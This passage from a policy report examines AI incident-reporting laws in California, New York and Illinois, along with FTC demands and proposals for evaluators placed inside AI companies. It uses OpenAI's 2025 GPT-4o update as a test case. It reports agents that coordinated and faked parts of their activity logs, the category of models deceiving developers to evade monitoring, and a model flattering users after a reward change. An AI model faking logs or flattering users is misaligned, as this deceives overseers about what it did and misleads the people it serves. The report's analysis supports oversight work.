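The second reason is open to argument. SB 53 also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer. Outside investigators found that agents had coordinated and faked parts of their activity logs. The office could therefore have argued that this was reportable deception, but it would also have had to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

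Snow told legislators that the state had learned of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from voluntary public disclosures. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Since the first disclosures, the office's staff have briefed developers on what the law requires, and Snow said more meetings were planned.

The office does not appear to have published any count of reports by early December 2026, but its first annual report is not due until January 1, 2027. That report will contain only anonymised and combined information, so an emergency planner may not be able to learn from it which company's model caused a problem. If the total is zero, readers will also have to work out whether there were no incidents, none met the reporting threshold, or nobody reported them.

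Lawmakers are already reconsidering the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. In September he joined legislators from New York and Illinois in calling for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). The Assembly reviewed SB 53's results and questioned company executives at a hearing on October 27 (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

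### New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that would have required large developers to let the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services read their unredacted safety protocols. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor each year and send the division a summary of the audit. This would have given the division a stronger right of access than California's emergency office has.

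New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law much more closely than the draft did. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

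In New York, developers will send incident reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. They will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. The office can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

There is a good case for choosing a financial regulator, because its examiners are used to reading companies' confidential files and few emergency managers have that experience. But the regulator has less reason than emergency managers do to think about what a chatbot will tell people during a flood, and the state's emergency planners may now depend on the department to pass on what it learns.

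In July 2026, Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large developers will need an annual independent audit, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could correct a basic weakness of published frameworks, since an auditor can compare what a company wrote with what its engineers did.

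California has moved towards audits but does not yet require them. Wiener's vetoed bill would have required them every year. The state has since passed two laws on auditors, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a public register. On November 18, 2026, the governor's office proposed further measures, none of which is law yet. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends state safety standards, mandatory independent testing during training as well as after release, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

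### Whether the April 2025 change would have reached an office

All three laws are newer than the GPT-4o update. If OpenAI made the same change today, the Office of Emergency Services would probably not learn of it through SB 53.

OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4o, which might fall below the threshold for a frontier model. At the August hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru told legislators that a model below the threshold had been involved in her company's incidents, and asked whether the threshold was right.

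If the model qualified, OpenAI would have to publish a transparency report for the update only if it counted as a "substantially modified version". Developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial, and OpenAI had expected this update to be subtle. Even a full report would not have revealed the cause, because it must cover the release date, languages, intended uses and assessments of catastrophic risk, but not how the developer trained the model or what changed since the last version.

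Flattery is also not a critical safety incident. Even a death linked to a chatbot's advice would probably not qualify, because the definition covers only stolen or altered model weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm and deception of the developer. The summaries of internal use would not cover the update either, since it was for the public. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees who manage the risk of critical incidents, so a tester who thought a model's tone was wrong would have to rely on other laws.

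The answer is probably the same in New York, because a shorter reporting deadline makes no difference to an event that nobody has to report. The new office could perhaps use its rulemaking power to ask for more. In Illinois, the answer depends largely on what auditors have to examine. If they check whether a developer has followed a framework about catastrophic risk, they will have no reason to look for flattery. OpenAI has promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, but an auditor could check that promise only if the audit covered it.

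A small addition to the transparency report would reveal such a change. Developers could list every reward signal they had added, removed or reweighted since the previous version. They could publish the list and give the weights to the state in confidence. OpenAI has already shown that a company can name a signal publicly.

An entry that read "added: user ratings" would not, though, have alarmed many officials on its own in April 2025. OpenAI notes that this signal is often useful. The developer would also need to list what it had tested for after the change, and a reader would then have seen that the list included no test for flattery.

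### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, could have obtained details of the reward change by asking for them. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. Gilbert and colleagues also named the FTC among the intended readers of Reward Reports.

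In September 2025, the FTC sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from users' engagement, and how their chatbots generate responses. A complete answer about engagement and responses might well describe a reward based on user ratings, although the FTC's public summary does not mention training rewards.

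The FTC's demands in 2026 were part of an investigation into possible violations. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

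The FTC's powers fit a case like GPT-4o better than the state laws do, because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without showing that 50 people might die. However, it has to know what to request, as NHTSA did with Tesla. Before OpenAI's post of May 2, 2025, nobody outside the company had much reason to ask about thumbs-up ratings. After the post, an FTC lawyer could have requested the weights, the testers' comments and the trial results by name.

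The FTC Act bars the Federal Trade Commission from publishing trade secrets but lets it share confidential files with federal and state law-enforcement agencies that promise to protect them. A state attorney general could therefore read OpenAI's answers, but it is unclear whether an emergency-management office would qualify.

Legislators can have even more trouble getting records than regulators do. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident "to little avail".

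### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator working inside a company could see a new reward signal before its release, without having to guess that it existed. Several people proposed such evaluators in late 2026, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would also let the government block risky training. In Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

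On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced a California bill, described in her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that it would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

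A resident evaluator at OpenAI in April 2025 could have learned of the new signal and heard the testers' doubts. But OpenAI's managers had also heard those doubts and released the model anyway. The evaluator would have made a difference only if they had a duty to report the disagreement, an office to report it to, and a mandate that covered more than catastrophes.

Access required by law would be better than access by invitation, because evaluators appointed under a statute would not have to accept a developer's limits on what they can investigate. When OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident, it limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

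#### Staff

Reading the reports that state laws already require should not take many people. If ten companies each sent California a summary every three months, one analyst could read all 40 in a year. Checking them would be much harder, because somebody would have to understand the training behind every major update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, and each combined many smaller changes. At that rate, ten companies with one model each would produce 50 major updates a year.

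Few people can do that, and AI companies compete to hire them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, accepts that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate. The report's contributors show how small this field is. One of its writers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

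#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator. Critics of AI regulation often use it more specifically, for the worry that the leading companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

That worry is reasonable for a licensing system. It applies less to the current state laws, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue, because an audit that costs a few million dollars would not ruin a company of that size. If the ASSURE Act brings in smaller companies, the cost will need to be in proportion to their size.

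Capture in the ordinary sense seems the greater danger for resident evaluators. They would work beside the engineers they assess, depend on them for explanations and perhaps hope for a job with them. Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator came under pressure from their own managers. Auditors paid by the company have a similar problem, because they may lose the contract if they write a harsh report.

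A legislature could reduce these risks by having the state choose and pay the evaluators, move them between companies every year or two, and bar them for a time from working for a company they have assessed. It should also require evaluators to send the state a dated copy of the reward signals, weights and test results for each major release. Otherwise, whenever an evaluator left, the state would lose much of what that evaluator had learned.
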